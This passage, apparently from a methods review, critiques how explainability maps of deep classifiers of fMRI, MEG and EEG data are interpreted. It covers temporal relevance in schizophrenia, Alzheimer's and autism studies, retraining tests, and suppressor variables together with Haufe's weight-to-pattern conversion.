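| Autism | 314 | 255 |

Each scan had 53 channels, which were networks of brain regions that a statistical method had extracted from the data. One LSTM read windows of 20 time steps, and another combined the results for the whole scan. Both used attention to counter the fading described earlier. Before this training, the model had learned from healthy volunteers' scans to match windows with the scans they came from.

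The researchers computed maps with integrated gradients, kept the top 5% of cells, and counted how many channels remained at each time step. The counts had sharp peaks in patients with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease and were flatter in the controls for those disorders. In autism, patients and controls didn't differ. Because time points don't correspond across resting scans, the researchers compared how concentrated the relevance was, not when it occurred. They measured concentration with the earth mover's distance, which here is the least amount of "moving" needed to turn the counts into an even spread.

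When calculated along the time axis, this measure depends on where importance falls as well as how concentrated it is. With four time steps, a single peak at step 1 has a distance of 1.5 from an even spread, while an equally sharp peak at step 2 has a distance of 1. Two peaks at steps 1 and 3 have a distance of only 0.5. A model that gives most importance to the end of the scan would therefore score as more concentrated than one with several sharp peaks in the middle.

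Even if the peaks are real, they may not be brief episodes of illness. Head movement changes the signal in many channels at once for a few time steps, and this count picks out such events. Rahman and colleagues corrected for movement and excluded people who moved more than 3 millimetres or 3 degrees, but smaller movements can still affect the signal. One could check whether the peaks coincide with movements recorded by the scanner software. The classifier may also detect specific signs of illness and default to "control" when it finds none. Only the maps for patients would then have peaks, regardless of the underlying brain activity.

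A later study from the same group suggests that training also affects how concentrated relevance is in time. Iqbal, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Self-Supervised Dynamic Neuroimaging Using Time Reversal*, pretrained a network to tell whether a scan was running forwards or backwards, then trained it to detect schizophrenia. On the dataset that Rahman and colleagues had used, pretraining raised the median AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84, and relevance became more concentrated in time. Iqbal and colleagues connect this to the episodic nature of schizophrenia, which I doubt because episodes last weeks or months and a resting scan lasts minutes. If pretraining changes how brief the apparent signs of a disorder are, their brevity is partly due to the network.

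### Retraining on the top 5%

Rahman and colleagues checked their maps with a method they call "retain and retrain". They kept the top 5% of cells in each scan, replaced the rest with zeros and calculated the correlation between every pair of channels. They then trained a new, simpler classifier on those correlations. For all three disorders, it did much better than the same classifier trained on a random 5% of cells.

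The result is weaker than it looks. A correlation between two channels can be estimated only from time steps at which both have a value. Keeping 5% of cells at random leaves both channels of a pair at only about one time step in 400, so there are almost no correlations to learn from. The highest-ranked cells often fall at the same time steps, so they preserve more of the correlations even if those time steps are nothing special. Keeping all channels at randomly chosen time steps would be a fairer comparison.

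The new classifier can also infer the original classifier's decision from the positions of the zeros. Suppose two channels each keep one cell out of 20, with a value of 3. The correlation between the channels is 1 if the two cells fall at the same time step and −0.05 if they don't. The correlation thus depends on the positions of the kept cells, and, as in other retraining tests, the new classifier could learn the classes from this layout alone. To test for this, one could keep the layout of each map but fill it with readings from another person's scan. If the new classifier still did well, it would be relying on the layout rather than the brain activity.

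### Timing without order

The order of the time steps may matter less in resting scans than one would think. Popov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for fMRI time-series classification*, applied one small network $h$ to each time step separately and averaged the results:

$$S_c(X) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_c(x_t)$$

This model gives the same answer whatever the order of the time steps. It still competed with much more complex models at detecting schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and autism, although two large transformers did better on the biggest datasets. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the time steps of the training scans but not the test scans. This usually made an LSTM slightly worse and often improved a transformer.

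Some moments can matter more than others even in a model that ignores their order. In the formula, each time step contributes exactly $h_c(x_t)/T$ to the class score, so the time profile needs no baseline, filler or gradient. Popov and colleagues plotted $h$ and saw stretches in which the score for one class stayed above the other. The channels were harder to interpret because, in the saliency maps, so many brain regions differed between patients and controls that the researchers could draw no conclusion about any of them.

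Order seemed to matter more in a study of people watching films. Misra, Surampudi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning brain dynamics for decoding and predicting individual differences*, trained a recurrent network to recognise which of 15 clips a person was watching. Its accuracy rose during the first minute and then settled at about 89%. When they shuffled the time steps of the test scans, accuracy fell to 54%, still far above the chance level of 8%. The two studies differed both in the kind of scan they used and in what they tested. Shuffling only the test scans shows that a trained network relies on order, while shuffling the training scans shows whether a network can learn to perform well without it.

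Misra and colleagues also made saliency maps over time. For a clip from *Star Wars*, saliency in several regions started high and declined over the first minute, while accuracy rose. High saliency therefore didn't mark the times when the model was most accurate. Removing the most salient regions hurt accuracy more than removing random regions of the same brain network. Because this test used saliency averaged over time, it supports the choice of regions but doesn't test the choice of moments.

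### Autism and a three-minute film

Brain recordings from people watching the same film can be aligned in time without repeated trials. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporally-resolved deep learning reveals autism symptom-specific neural signatures during naturalistic social experiences*, used this to look for moments when brain activity differs between autistic children and other children. In the main analysis, 214 autistic children and 239 controls watched *The Present*, an animated film about a boy and a disabled dog. One branch of the classifier averaged over the whole film, and the other gave each time step an attention weight.

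The classifier was 73% accurate with the film and 63% with resting scans of equal length. With a clip from *Despicable Me*, it was 64% accurate for the full ten minutes but 70% for a sad section in which three girls return to an orphanage. Li and colleagues conclude that the differences appear mainly in emotionally demanding scenes.

These figures should be compared with the accuracy achievable from sex alone, rather than with 50%. The classifier also received each child's age, sex and scanning site, and boys were far more common among the autistic children. Labelling every boy autistic and every girl a control would be right for 61% of the children in the film sample and 62% in the resting sample. The resting scans thus added little to the accuracy from sex alone, while the film scans added about 12 percentage points. Li and colleagues report that the model kept its advantage after they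 removed the influence of age, sex and site.

The researchers shifted the brain signal by 4 seconds to allow for the lag in the fMRI response, then found six stretches of film in which the attention weights differed between the groups of children. The film has about 250 time steps, so at their threshold of p < 0.05, about 12 would pass by chance if the steps were independent. Neighbouring steps in fMRI are similar, so chance results tend to come in runs, which can look like events. A safer test would shuffle the children's group labels many times, retrain the classifier each time and count how often six such stretches appear.

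Li and colleagues also report correlations above 0.70 between the attention weights and integrated gradients. This suggests that the attention weights reflect what the model used, but both measures come from the same model, so the agreement doesn't confirm that the six events occurred in the brain.

The researchers related the relevance at each event in the film to the severity of the children's symptoms. The event with the largest weight was the moment when the boy notices how hard the dog is running despite its disability. They interpret this as more relevance in children with more severe symptoms, but the event's weight is positive (0.66) and the weights of the two main symptom scores are negative (−0.57 and −0.69), which would normally mean the opposite. Later they describe the finding as *reduced activation*, which their measure can't show because it averages the absolute values of integrated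 gradients. The timing is also uncertain by a couple of seconds. If a child's blood flow lags by 6 seconds instead of 4, the event belongs 2 seconds earlier in the film, possibly in a different shot.

### A channel that only cancels noise

There is a more general objection to reading any of these maps as a picture of the brain. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can give a large weight to a channel that contains no signal of interest. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) builds on an example of theirs with two channels:

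$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $z$ is the brain's response, which is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, and $d$ is noise that reaches both channels, such as an electrical disturbance. Channel 2 records only this noise, but the best classifier still uses both channels because $x_1 - x_2 = z$, which identifies the task every time. A channel like $x_2$ is called a *suppressor variable*.

Suppose the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability. In the first task, the contributions with a baseline of zero are:

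| Noise | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Contribution of channel 1 | Contribution of channel 2 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, channel 2 seems to supply all the evidence for the task, and channel 1 seems to count against it. The gradient is just as misleading, since its size is 1 for both channels. A masking test wouldn't expose the error either. The classifier does rely on channel 2, so setting that channel to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and the test would confirm that channel 2 is important.

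The same problem can occur across time points. Let $x_2$ be a channel's value just before a picture appears and $x_1$ its value just after, with a slow drift $d$ in both. A good classifier subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ to remove the drift. Its map then shows importance before the picture appears, when brain activity can't yet depend on which picture is coming.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists several popular attribution methods that credit suppressor variables, and notes that gradient methods and LRP inherit the problem from linear model weights. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many of these methods also did poorly on artificial data where the researchers knew which inputs were related to the label. Brain recordings are especially prone to the problem because their channels share so much noise. In *Interpretability of Multivariate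 Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (2017), Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues list strong correlations between inputs, weak signals and the large number of inputs among the reasons why maps of classifier weights are hard to interpret.

### From filters to patterns

The remedy from Haufe and colleagues is to convert the weights $w$ into a *pattern* $a$, which describes how the signal that the classifier extracts appears in each channel. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as

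$$a = \Sigma_X w$$

where $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, $z$ has a variance of 1 and $d$ a variance of 9, so

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the noise channel gets zero. EEG researchers call $w$ a spatial filter and $a$ an activation pattern, as *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* explains. Trocellier and colleagues used such patterns to interpret CSP+LDA.

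The pattern is also the covariance between each input and the classifier's output. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* calculates it this way for a model that predicts age from brain connections. One can do the same for a deep network by recording its output for many scans and calculating each cell's covariance with that output. This requires one number per cell instead of the full covariance matrix, which would have about 240 million entries for an fMRI recording with 15,480 cells.

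But a pattern no longer describes what the model uses. If a third channel records $z$ with its own noise and the classifier ignores it, its weight is 0, but its pattern value is 1, the same as for channel 1, because it varies with the output. In fMRI, where neighbouring time steps are very similar, a pattern can therefore spread over many time steps that the classifier never used. Csaky and colleagues add that the conversion from weights to patterns works only for linear models, gives no pattern for a single trial and is less effective with tens or hundreds of classes.

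Averaging signed contributions over trials is another partial remedy. In the table, the noise channel's average contribution is 0 because the noise is positive as often as it is negative. Averaging requires trials aligned in time, which resting scans lack, and signed scores, which saliency maps don't provide. The method is exact only for linear models.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses a stricter remedy. It defines importance by the data alone, so an input counts as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. This excludes the noise channel, but it can also exclude real evidence. Suppose a channel is randomly +1 or −1 at each of two moments, and the label depends on whether the two values match. Neither value alone is related to the label, so both would count as unimportant, although together they determine it. The paper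 leaves nonlinear cases like this to future work.

### Claims about the model and claims about the brain

A relevance map and a pattern are more useful together. A moment with high relevance and a pattern value near zero may only help the model cancel noise, or it may matter in combination with another moment. A moment with low relevance and a high pattern value contains information that the model either did not use or found elsewhere. If both are high, the model probably relied on activity that differs between the tasks.

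In the MEG study, the shuffling test supports the claim that the model's accuracy depended on activity around 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The separate decoders support the claim that brain activity at that time differs from one picture to another. Neither shows that the differences begin at 150 milliseconds, because they may begin before they peak. A low score at 400 milliseconds wouldn't show that the brain had stopped processing the picture either. As Csaky and colleagues note, an input can contain information about the picture even if shuffling it has no effect on the model.

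No map of a classifier can show whether the brain *uses* the activity at 150 milliseconds to recognise the picture, because the activity might be a by-product of processing elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to interfere with the brain itself. For example, they could apply a magnetic pulse over the visual areas and test whether people recognise pictures less well when the pulse comes at 150 milliseconds than at another time.
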